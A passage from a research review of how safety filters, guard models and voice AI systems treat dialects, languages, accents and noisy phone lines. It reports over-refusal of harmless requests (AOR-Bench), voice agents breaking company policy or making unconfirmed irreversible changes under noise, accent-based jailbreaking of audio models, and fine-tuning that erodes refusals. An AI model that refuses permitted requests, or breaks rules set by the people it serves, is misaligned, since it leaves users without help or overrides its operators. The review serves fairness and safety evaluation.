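The model trained only on standard English was 95% accurate on average, so an overall score would have hidden how poorly it performed for the worst-off group. Balanced training data removed the difference completely, and a training set with only 1% dialect, about 40 prompts, removed nearly all of it.

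That result is encouraging, but the classifier would probably be less accurate with real users. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the classifier only had to learn one program's version of each dialect. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, and the harmless ones were photo captions that GPT-5.4 had expanded with phrases such as "35mm lens". Accuracy close to 100% suggests that the classifier could separate the two by style without learning much about harm.

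A developer with very few dialect examples can show them to the classifier more often during training. When 99.5% of the training examples were in standard English, this cut the difference in false alarms from 5.2 points to 3.0, but results varied so widely between the ten runs that the improvement is uncertain. A more complicated method, which trains the classifier to do as well as possible on the group it handles worst, did almost no better, at 2.9 points.

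The experiment makes unbalanced training data a plausible cause of NSFW-T's false alarms. It doesn't explain why OpenAI's filter misses harmful prompts, because the retrained classifiers detected them about equally well in every variety.

### Five systems in eleven languages

A filter may also work better in some languages than in others. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared five open systems on hate speech in eleven languages. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. The guard models were the 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard, which supports all eleven languages.

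The test statements come from HateCheck and its multilingual version, which experts wrote to expose the weaknesses of hate-speech detectors. The hateful statements here contain no slurs, swearing or open insults, so a system can't find them by vocabulary alone. The harmless ones resemble hate speech. In some, for example, a person quotes a hateful remark to object to it. False-alarm rates on such statements will be much higher than on everyday text.

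| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The test set's Hindi is written in Latin letters, as many people type it online. Both guard models raise the fewest false alarms on this romanised Hindi, but they also miss more hate in it than in any other language tested, so false alarms alone don't show how well the models serve these speakers. The word list is an extreme case. It raised no false alarms in romanised Hindi because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, and it also missed all of the implicit hate.

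These error rates depend on where a developer sets the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more hate but also flags more harmless text. To compare the systems without choosing a cut-off, Sabadin and colleagues used AUC, which Aziz and colleagues applied to harm scores inside models. Here AUC measures how reliably a system ranks hateful statements above harmless ones, and 0.5 again means chance.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
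|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The last column averages the share of hateful statements and the share of harmless statements that individual native speakers labelled correctly. For a yes-or-no decision, this average equals AUC.

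AUC shows which problems a developer could fix by moving the cut-off. PolyGuard flags 60.7% of the harmless English statements, but its AUC of 0.87 means that it usually ranks hate above harmless statements. A higher cut-off would therefore remove many false alarms, though the filter would miss moderately more hate. In Arabic, where its AUC is 0.59, no cut-off would work well.

Larger guard models did much better in nine of the eleven languages, where the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both its larger version and PolyGuard. The larger models stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, the two languages where the small model did worst. As a result, the AUC gap between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.29 for the larger Qwen3Guard and 0.33 for PolyGuard.

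Native speakers did well on both the Arabic and Hindi statements, so the statements can be classified. On romanised Hindi, the older toxicity classifier reached an AUC of 0.64, its best result in any language and better than all three guard models.

Across eleven languages, the five systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions are in French, but they are weak evidence that the systems work well there, because the French annotators labelled 55% of the harmless statements hateful.

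Developers built the guard models to judge requests to an AI model under a broad safety policy, but Sabadin and colleagues gave them hateful remarks as if these were requests. A guard model that does poorly on implicit hate may still do well on requests for help with a crime. In the dialect study by Abdelnasser and colleagues, a Qwen3Guard model judged Arabic replies far better than its near-chance ranking of implicit hate in Arabic would suggest.

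The paper also argues that filters should detect harmful behaviour, such as asking a child to keep a secret, instead of harmful words. All three authors have a commercial interest in that argument through Tuteliq, a company that develops such systems. Sabadin is its founder and chief executive, Harding is a co-founder, and Kingston is a senior advisor. The test includes no Tuteliq product, and others can check the numbers because it uses public data and comes with its code. It shows that existing systems do poorly, but it doesn't include a behaviour-based system, so it gives no evidence that one would do better.

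### Filters for African languages and Singlish

None of those eleven languages is truly low-resource. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on their intended task, judging prompts to an AI model, in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Twi and Wolof. Grok 3 wrote harmless and harmful prompts about the same local situation, software translated them, and native speakers labelled and corrected them.

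The researchers report F1, which combines the share of a filter's flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts it flags. About half of the prompts are harmful, so random guessing would score around 50%. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1% or less. Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harmful prompts, while the others erred mostly by flagging harmless ones, so users of two products in the same language could have opposite complaints.

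General-purpose models did much better than the specialised filters. One open model with 9 billion parameters and extra training on African languages reached 90.6%, which shows that a model of moderate size can make these judgements. Azime and colleagues also trained a filter with only 270 million parameters and found it competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than thirty times its size. But ShieldGemma averaged only 53.1%, and the small filter had trained on prompts from the same process that produced the test.

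Local training also helped in Singlish. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a filter for text from Singapore that scored 87.1% on a Singlish test, against 64.0% for OpenAI's moderation service. When the researchers added random misspellings and changed capitals and punctuation, LionGuard 2 scored 85.6% and OpenAI's service 52.2%. OpenAI's 12-point drop is much larger than the effect of typing errors in the image-prompt study, so its filter may be less robust to messy text than that study suggests.

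A filter's performance in a dialect can also vary with the type of harm. *Lost in Localization* (2025) reports that, on Singlish text, Amazon's Bedrock filter had an F1 of 71.2% for hateful content but only 27.2% for self-harm. These scores and LionGuard's have no matching test in standard English, so they show that filters can be weak in Singlish but not how much of the weakness is due to dialect.

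### How much comes from the test itself?

A filter can have different false-alarm rates for two groups because it treats them differently or because their test sentences differ. Wang and Song (2026) separated these explanations for hate speech in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They gave four general-purpose language models 421 HateCheck sentences, each in seven versions that differed only in the group named. The groups included women, Muslims and Black people.

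One of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people in the full test set and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, the gap between Black people and other groups shrank to 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. The test set includes sentences with such slurs for only some of the groups.

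The disparity in missed hate speech did not shrink in the same way. Two models missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. One of them classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The make-up of a test can therefore explain much of one disparity but almost none of another.

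Wang and Song compared sentences about different people, not sentences in different dialects or languages, so their result is a warning about method and does not refute the dialect studies. The warning applies most directly to comparisons between unmatched texts, such as those by Sabadin and colleagues. Their statements in different languages are not translations of one another, and their harmless statements include reclaimed slurs only in English, which makes the English false-alarm rates hard to compare with those for other languages.

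*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of sentences from the web that mention Central Americans. But 99.3% of those sentences also contained a term from a list of sexual vocabulary, so their subject matter probably explains more of the flag rate than the mention of Central Americans does.

Sometimes a difference remains after these checks. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested how well AI systems detect sexism in 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers labelled the comments in each dialect. The systems did worst on Egyptian Arabic. The researchers checked whether the Egyptian comments contained more sexism, caused more disagreement among annotators or were further from standard Arabic, but these factors did not fully explain the lower scores.

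Kim and colleagues' prompts largely avoid the objection because each dialect prompt has a standard version with the same content. They are therefore the best evidence here that a filter can respond to dialect itself, despite doubts about how natural they are.

Tests that use matched sentences also miss some of the ways filters treat dialect speakers differently. Sap and colleagues ran examples through Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while an equivalent in African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday", scored 95%, although speakers of the dialect do not consider it toxic. A filter that flagged "ass" equally often in every dialect would pass a test in which both versions of a sentence contained the word, but it would still block more harmless messages from people who use the word in ordinary conversation.

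## Does a speaker's accent change how a voice model responds to unsafe requests?

An accent can affect a voice model's answer directly, when an audio language model responds to the sound itself, or indirectly, by causing errors in the transcript. In a cascaded system, an accent can affect the answer only through transcript errors, because the language model receives only text.

Evidence on whether accent directly affects a model's response to unsafe requests is limited. One study found that the severity of answers to harmful requests varies with accent in two small models. Another found that refusals barely change when the voices become more varied, but it did not test accent separately. Both used synthetic accents. The evidence on transcription errors is much stronger because it comes from recordings of real speakers, but that research did not measure refusals.

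### Six accents and a four-level scale

Aloufi and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal 350 harmful requests, 50 from each of seven categories, and 350 harmless ones. A speech synthesiser produced 48 versions of each request, with the same words but different combinations of gender, emotion and accent. The accents were American, English, Irish, Australian, Indian and one broad category labelled "African".

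A judge model rated each reply to a harmful request on the scale from the main safety test, which runs from R0 (refusal) through R1 (harmless answer) and R2 (risky content with a warning) to R3 (plainly harmful content). For example, if a user asks for insults about a man's hairstyle, a reply that offers some "playful" ones is R2.

To compare accents, the researchers adapted equalized odds, a fairness criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. For a yes-or-no decision, it requires that people whose cases are alike have the same chance of a "yes" whatever group they belong to. Ordinal Equalized Odds extends this to ordered levels. The natural reading is that, for the same harmful requests, the share of replies at or above each level should be equal for every accent. If $S$ is the level of a reply and $a$ and $b$ are two accents, then

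$$P(S\ge k\mid a)=P(S\ge k\mid b)\quad\text{for }k=1,2,3$$

The paper prints no formula for scoring how far a model departs from this. One simple choice is to average the three absolute differences:

$$\text{gap}(a,b)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\bigl|P(S\ge k\mid a)-P(S\ge k\mid b)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model receives the same 100 harmful requests in two accents and replies as follows (the figures are invented).

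| Accent | R0 | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 8 | 12 |

The share of replies at R1 or above is 50% for both accents. The share at R2 or above is 10% for accent A and 20% for accent B, and the share at R3 is 4% for A and 12% for B. The differences are therefore 0, 10 and 8 points, an average of 6. A test that counted only refusals would show no difference between these accents, although speakers with accent B get three times as many plainly harmful answers.

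In the actual results, Phi-4 had smaller gaps overall than Qwen2-Audio. Phi-4's largest gaps were between the African accent and the English and American ones, while Qwen2-Audio's were between the Indian accent and the American and Australian ones. The paper shows these gaps in a heat map and does not report which accent drew more harmful answers. In the example, the gap would still be 6 points if the two rows were swapped. Qwen2-Audio may therefore give users with Indian accents either more dangerous help or more refusals than users with American accents, and a developer would need opposite remedies for these two problems.

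Some of the measured gap could also be noise. The score is based on absolute differences, which can't be negative, so chance variation alone pushes it above zero, and the judge's errors add to that variation. A human labeller agreed with the judge on the safety level of only 34 out of 50 replies. The judge worked only from text, so its errors should not directly favour any accent.

Differences in comprehension may also contribute. If a model misunderstands African-accented requests more often, it will give more off-target replies to them, and many of those will count as R1. The researchers removed misunderstood requests from their main safety test, but they list comprehension as a separate measure in the accent test.

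The main safety test, which produced the refusal rates of about 50% for Phi-4 and 46% for Qwen2-Audio, did not vary accent. It compared 1,400 harmful requests spoken in one synthetic American-accented female voice with the same requests as text. On the paper's relative measure, safety was about 31% worse in speech for Qwen2-Audio and about 22% worse for Phi-4. These losses come from the move to speech and don't show whether accent affects safety.

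### Refusals when the voices vary

In VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues presented harmful requests as text, as clean speech in neutral voices, and as "diverse" speech, in which the speaker's accent, age, gender or emotion varied and some clips had background sound. The table shows the share of these requests that each model refused.

| Model | English text | English clean speech | English diverse speech | Chinese clean speech | Chinese diverse speech |
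|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% | 93.5% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | not tested | 97.0% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 96.3% | 95.8% |

Diverse voices changed the English refusal rate by no more than 0.7 percentage points in any model, including two reasoning versions that are not in the table. In Chinese, where the voices included accents from Shanghai, Henan and Sichuan, the refusal rate fell in all eight models, by up to 3.4 points.

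These rates are far higher than the 46% to 50% that Aloufi and colleagues found, in large part because Wang and colleagues count safe redirections and deflections as refusals. If R1 replies counted as refusals too, Phi-4 would score about 90% and Qwen2-Audio about 88%.

The stable English results rule out a large effect of accent on these models but not a modest one. If accented voices made up a fifth of the diverse clips, a 20-point fall in refusals for those voices would lower the average by 4 points, which would be visible in the table. A 3-point fall would lower the average by only 0.6 points, which is within the changes the researchers observed. The decline in the Chinese results could come from regional accents, but also from children's voices, emotional delivery or background noise.

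VoxSafeBench also tests fairness with spoken questions about two equally qualified people who differ in one stated trait, such as gender. The fair response is to stay neutral. On English questions about competence, Gemini-3-Pro stayed neutral 53.1% of the time in clean speech and 53.3% in diverse speech, and most other models were similarly stable. The main exception was the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni, whose rate of neutral answers rose from 13.6% to 29.8%. The voice belongs to the person asking, so the test shows that varying it seldom changes how a model judges other people.

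### Can the models tell accents apart?

If a model can't detect an accent, the accent can affect its response only by causing it to misunderstand words. Wang and colleagues asked models whether a speaker sounded native or non-native. The stronger models were right 80.5% to 90.0% of the time, compared with 98.5% for people, while Kimi-Audio was right 51.0% of the time, which is close to chance.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) asked three models to name the accents of synthetic voices from six groups. The models answered "Mainstream US English" 95% of the time. Qwen3-Omni did best, naming 25.0% of the accents correctly, though it had scored 82.0% when asked only whether a speaker was native. It seems able to detect that an accent is unfamiliar but not to identify it.

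When a question invites a judgement about the speaker, some models do use the accent. In another VoxSafeBench task, two people say the same words, one with a native accent and one without, and the model must say, for instance, which of them is more likely to be smuggling explosives. The researchers ask each question twice, with the order of the speakers swapped, and calculate a Net Bias Score:

$$\text{NBS}=\frac{N_{\text{stereotype}}-N_{\text{counter}}}{N_{\text{stereotype}}+N_{\text{counter}}+N_{\text{neutral}}}\times 100$$

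If a model picks the non-native speaker 40 times and the native speaker 25 times, and stays neutral 35 times, its score is +15. On the same recordings, Gemini-3-Flash scored +15.2 when the question was in English and +63.0 when it was in Chinese. Gemini-3-Pro scored +7.8 in English, which could be chance, and +57.9 in Chinese. GPT-4o-Audio scored close to zero in both languages. The format exaggerates the bias somewhat because it offers no neutral option. Adding one lowered the average score across all the biases tested, including those about gender and emotion, from 14.5 to 8.9.

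This kind of bias does not necessarily affect refusals, because models often fail to act on what a voice reveals about the speaker, even when they should. Qwen3-Omni recognised a child's voice 90.0% of the time, but adapted its answer in only 0.5% of cases where a child asked for something unsafe for children, such as how to use a power drill. Gemini-3-Pro recognised the child 83.1% of the time and adapted 39.5% of its answers. The share of adapted answers rose to 85.0% when the researchers stated in words that the speaker was a child. This failure is serious, but it may also explain why refusals are so stable across voices.

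### Harmless requests

Accent could also make a model decline harmless requests, but there is even less evidence on this. The 12 models in *AOR-Bench* declined between 17.8% and 66.2% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Rates that high leave room for accent to make a considerable difference, but the benchmark varied only the speaker's gender, emotion and speed.

Other studies have measured the quality of answers. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026), the share of low-quality answers ranged from 15% to 33% across combinations of accent and gender. The sample was too small to distinguish this difference from chance, but a real disparity of that size would be serious.

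Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, tested how well models understood speech in different voices. A synthesiser read 120 short texts, each paired with a question about its content, in 24 voices that differed in gender, age and accent. The paper reports that two closed models showed the same pattern of disparity between voices as the open speech encoders. Unclear audio is an unlikely cause, because the researchers had regenerated any clip in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong. A model that misunderstands harmless texts more often in one accent may also misunderstand harmful requests, but the study did not test any.

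### The trouble with machine-made accents

Researchers use synthetic voices because recordings of two speakers differ in far more than accent, including the microphone, the room and often the words. A synthesiser can produce pairs of prompts that have the same words and recording conditions and differ only in accent.

However, nobody knows how closely these voices resemble the people they represent. In Wang and colleagues' study, two listeners identified each accent correctly more than 90% of the time. But neither listener was a native speaker of all the varieties, and an exaggerated accent may be easier to recognise than a real one. The researchers also had three people record some of the scripts. No average result changed by more than 3.2 points, but this check covered emotion, gender and background sounds, not accent.

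Their quality control also removed some of the hardest cases. They discarded any clip in which Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong, which eliminated 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the varieties of Chinese. This keeps unintelligible audio out of the safety test, but real callers include people whom Whisper misunderstands. The refusal rates for diverse English speech therefore describe accented speech that is easier to transcribe than average.

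The method used to synthesise an accent may also affect the results. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025), a study of deliberate attacks, found average harmful-response rates of about 2.5% with one kind of synthetic accent and 11.4% with another, though the two kinds also represented different groups of speakers. A test will overstate the effect of accent if models react to oddities that the synthesiser introduces, and understate it if the synthetic speech is more fluent than a real person's.

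None of these safety studies had real speakers with different accents read the same harmful requests. Such a study is feasible, since Meta's Fair-Speech collection, made to test speech recognition, has about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States reading the same set of sentences.

### Errors in the transcript

For a cascaded system, the relevant measure is the word error rate. It adds up the words that a recogniser replaces, leaves out or inserts, and divides by the number of words the person said:

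$$\text{WER}=\frac{\text{substitutions}+\text{deletions}+\text{insertions}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

Word error rate measures how often a transcript is wrong, but it is a poor guide to how often the errors matter. For example, "How do I alter a prescription to get more painkillers" has ten words. If the recogniser writes "order" for "alter", the word error rate is 10% and the request looks far more innocent. If it only drops "a", the rate is still 10% but the meaning survives.

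*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine speech recognisers on recordings from Common Voice, a collection in which volunteers read sentences aloud and report their own accents. The table shows the word error rates of five of the recognisers.

| Recogniser | Canadian | US | England | African | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 4.2% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 11.5% | 13.2% |
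| Whisper-large-v3 | 3.6% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 19.0% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 4.3% | 10.6% | 9.4% | 16.1% | 12.9% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.8% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.6% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Accuracy varies noticeably with accent even for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most consistent of these models. If its errors fell independently on each word, it would transcribe about 49% of fifteen-word requests from Canadian speakers without a mistake, but only 30% of those from Indian speakers. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual percentages are higher for both groups.

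Whisper-large-v3 invents text, which makes it less accurate on Indian accents than the smaller Whisper-medium. Insertions made up about half of its errors on the 511 Indian-accented recordings. Most were small grammatical words or loops of repeated words, but 9.3% changed the meaning. One speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper transcribed this as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A safety filter cannot detect that such a sentence is wrong, because it is fluent and plausible.

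The recognisers in the table transcribe speakers from England about as accurately as Americans, but *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of financial voice assistants, cites Common Voice error rates of 9.4% for American English and 14% to 15% for British varieties. The choice of recogniser and the mix of British accents could both explain why these results differ.

Accent also affects people who speak English as their first language. In the Fair-Speech recordings, all nine recognisers made the most errors on Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B got 8.5% of their words wrong, compared with 2.8% for white speakers. Everyone read the same sentences, so the difference can't come from the grammar of African American English, only from pronunciation or recording conditions. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers in five commercial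 recognisers. Errors are now much rarer for both groups, but there is no sign that the relative gap has closed, although the two sets of recordings are not comparable in difficulty.

To examine the trend more systematically, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. They compared the standard accent in each set with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream US and Vietnamese-accented English. The gap for a typical accent is smaller, because the study chose the worst-recognised accent in each set, from as many as 22.

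The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, which covers accents of the British Isles, it widened again with the latest releases. New models can also be much worse than old ones for particular speakers. For speakers whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda, the error rate on one set rose by 65 points between a version of Whisper and MMS, which Meta built to cover more than a thousand languages. Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. Of 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports, only 12 took accent diversity into account, while mainstream US English was always present. Developers may therefore miss a failure for Ugandan speakers that they would catch before release if it affected American speakers.

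These transcription errors probably lead to both unsafe answers and needless refusals, because a lost word can make a harmful request look harmless and an invented one can make a harmless request look alarming. How often either happens is unknown, because neither Ginjala and colleagues nor Metzger and colleagues gave the faulty transcripts to a language model to see what it would refuse.

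## What do phone lines and background noise do to safe behaviour?

A poor phone line can cause the same kinds of transcription errors as an accent that a recogniser handles badly, and it can affect any caller. Very few studies have measured how often models refuse requests over a phone line. Researchers who simulate phone calls usually measure whether a voice agent completes a task, such as exchanging a purchase. A few also record whether it broke a rule, for instance by giving account details to an impostor. There is fairly good evidence that noise disrupts tasks, but evidence about its effect on safety is limited and mostly indirect.

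### What a phone call removes

Traditional telephone codecs such as G.711 take speech sampled at 8 kHz, or 8,000 times a second, and compress it into fewer bits, as *On the Language and Gender Biases* (2025) explains. A recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate:

$$f_{\max}=\frac{8{,}000}{2}=4{,}000\text{ Hz}$$

A traditional phone line carries frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. Most of the energy in an "s" lies above that range, along with much of what distinguishes it from an "f". Over the phone both sounds become a faint hiss, which is why people say "S for sugar" when they spell out a name. Converting the call to a higher sampling rate afterwards does not by itself restore the missing frequencies.

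G.711 stores each sample in 8 bits and uses 64,000 bits a second. AMR-NB, an older mobile codec, uses between 4,750 and 12,200 bits a second. *Q-BWE* (2026) tested software that tries to restore the missing high frequencies. The software's results held up comparatively well with G.711 but were much worse with AMR-NB, so a test that uses only G.711 may understate the effect of a weak mobile connection.

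For some software, the lost frequencies matter more than the compression. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) tested programs that locate each word in a recording. Reducing the sampling rate to 8 kHz raised the average error of one program, Qwen3-ForcedAligner, from 30.1 to 52.7 milliseconds, and adding G.711 compression did not raise it further. Several other programs barely changed in either condition, so the same phone line can affect two programs very differently, although the test measured timing rather than recognition.

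Internet calls also lose packets, each of which typically holds 20 milliseconds of sound. At a loss rate of 3%, a ten-second request loses about 15 of its 500 packets, or 0.3 seconds of sound. Listeners may not notice these gaps if they are spread out, but several in a row can remove a short word such as "not".

### One misheard word

Suppose a tenant phones an AI assistant and asks, "How do I sue my landlord?" The phone line carries a narrow range of frequencies, which makes "s" harder to tell from "sh", and the speech recogniser transcribes the question as "How do I shoot my landlord?" The model declines to answer, which is a false refusal. If the recogniser makes the opposite error, a caller who asks how to shoot their landlord gets advice on the small claims court. The advice is harmless, but the system has missed a possible threat to someone's life.

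If the system can also end the call, as GPT-Live can, the tenant may be cut off as well as left without an answer. An agent can also cause harm when it mishears an ordinary request. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that hears "fifteen Oak Street" as "fifty" and sends a parcel to the wrong address. It could have avoided the mistake by asking the caller to repeat the number.

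Ivry and colleagues propose scoring such calls separately on whether the agent reached the goal and whether it broke a rule. An agent that sends the parcel to the wrong address, cancels the order and places a correct one has reached the goal but broken a rule. So has an agent that misses the number and guesses it correctly. The counts in their example are invented, but the distinction is useful for judging real results. Noise can stop an agent from doing what the caller wants (a task failure), lead it to do something it should not do (a safety failure), or both.

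Recognisers may also be less accurate on the speech that a safety filter most needs to catch. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that Whisper's errors on unsafe spoken dialogue varied with the type of harm. A small version of Whisper made up to nearly three times as many errors as a large one. The synthetic voices caused almost no errors in safe dialogues, so the researchers suggest that some unsafe content is inherently harder to recognise.

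### Refusals are rarely tested on a bad line

Developers usually test a voice model's refusals with clean synthetic speech. In the report on *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), for example, the model refused all 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, read out by Google's speech synthesiser. The test did not involve a phone line. It also included no harmless requests, so it could not detect false refusals.

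Some of the "diverse" clips that Wang and colleagues used had background sound, but the speakers varied too, so the results do not isolate the effect of noise.

Two smaller experiments changed only the noise, though neither measured how noise in a request affects refusals. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) added café and forest sounds at half, equal to and double the volume of the speech. The researchers found no stable effect on sycophancy, but they tested only those three volumes and call the result exploratory. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) put noise into the training data instead. Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 4.6% of AdvBench requests before further training on harmless recordings and to 87.1% afterwards. When the training recordings contained café noise, the figure afterwards was 1.0%, and with traffic noise it was 18.5%. Noise in training data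 can evidently affect what a model learns about refusing.

Background sound can also help a model by showing that an alarming request is harmless. In *AOR-Bench*, false refusals fell when the researchers described the background in text, which suggests that the models were making too little use of the sound itself. Software that removes such sounds as noise could therefore make false refusals more likely.

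### Task success on simulated calls

The best-known test of voice agents on realistic calls measures task success. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. A simulated customer with a synthetic voice spoke to the agent, and the researchers mainly checked whether the company's database ended in the right state.

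The agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks on clean calls and 26% to 38% on realistic calls, which added noise, dropped packets, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text.

The telephone line cannot explain the drop between clean and realistic calls, because both used G.711 coding at 8 kHz. It may explain part of the gap between voice and text, but so may the lack of time to reason during a live conversation. GPT-4.1, which answers without extended reasoning, completed only 54% of the tasks in text. The study included no calls without telephone coding, so it cannot isolate the line's effect.

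The researchers did separate the other factors on the 114 shop tasks. The table shows the share of these tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | Clean | Noise added | Accents added | Interruptions added | All added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% | 40% | 44% | 33% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 67% | 60% | 57% | 45% |
| xAI | 48% | 46% | 30% | 52% | 39% |

Noise, which here also includes muffled speech and packet loss of about 2%, lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4 percentage points. Accents lowered them by 10 points, and interruptions and other changes in turn-taking by 7. A drop of 4 points is only four or five tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain.

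Two people then examined failed calls. Of 48 failures on tasks that most agents had completed on clean calls but not on realistic ones, 16 began with the agent mishearing something and another 16 with faulty reasoning. Agents often got stuck checking the customer's identity because they misheard names and email addresses, even when the customer spelled them out.

An agent is right not to open an account when the name it has heard does not match, even though a failed identity check feels much like a refusal to a genuine customer. An agent that skipped the check would complete more tasks for genuine customers but would also help impostors, so a higher completion rate on noisy calls is not evidence of safer behaviour.

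### Does noise make agents break rules?

A second benchmark, *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), scores rule-breaking separately. It tested 12 voice agents on calls about flights, healthcare staffing and IT support. Its software can add accents, eight kinds of background noise and connection faults such as packet loss, alone or together. However, the published experiment used only a French accent, coffee-shop noise and the two combined, so it provides no evidence about connection faults.

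Besides task completion, the benchmark measures "faithfulness". An AI judge lowers this score if the agent breaks company policy, invents information or misreports what a database returned. For example, an agent would score lower if it made an irreversible change without a confirmation that the policy requires. Faithfulness is broader than safety, but it includes some failures that matter for safety.

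The table shows how coffee-shop noise changed both scores in six of the agents, in points out of 100.

| Agent | Type | Task completion | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 | Cascade | −19.9 | +1.0 |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4-mini | Cascade | −18.7 | +11.8 |
| Scribe + Gemini-3-Flash | Cascade | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, audio input | Audio language model | −0.4 | −9.2 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Audio language model | −5.5 | −5.0 |
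| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | Audio language model | −3.3 | −1.8 |

Noise significantly reduced task completion in four of the 12 agents, all of them among the seven cascades. It significantly reduced faithfulness in only one agent, the version of Gemini-3-Flash that takes audio input. That agent completed about as many tasks as it did without noise but made more serious mistakes, so measuring task completion alone would not have revealed the change.

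The stable faithfulness scores are limited evidence that the agents behave safely. An agent that gets stuck early in a call has fewer chances to break a rule, which may be why GPT-5.4-mini's score rose as its task completion fell. For cascades, the judge also compares the agent's actions with the transcript, not with what the caller said. If a caller asks for the 15th and the transcript reads "50th", an agent that asks for a valid date is behaving well. If the transcript reads "16th", an agent that books the 16th gives the caller the wrong flight and fails the task, but it can still count as faithful because nothing in the text revealed the mistake.

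This scoring rule may also explain why noise appeared to affect Gemini-3-Flash less in a cascade than with audio input. The judge counts an audio language model's mishearing against it, but scores a cascade's language model only on what it does with the transcript.

### Impostors on the line

Baali and Raj (2026), in *Inquesto Score*, simulated calls to a billing department. Some callers were impostors whom the agent should refuse, and their voices differed from the account holder's. Each agent took 306 calls in three acoustic conditions: clean audio, a telephone line (300 to 3,400 Hz with G.711) and a background of other voices. The synthetic callers fell into four groups: American women, American men, British women and British men.

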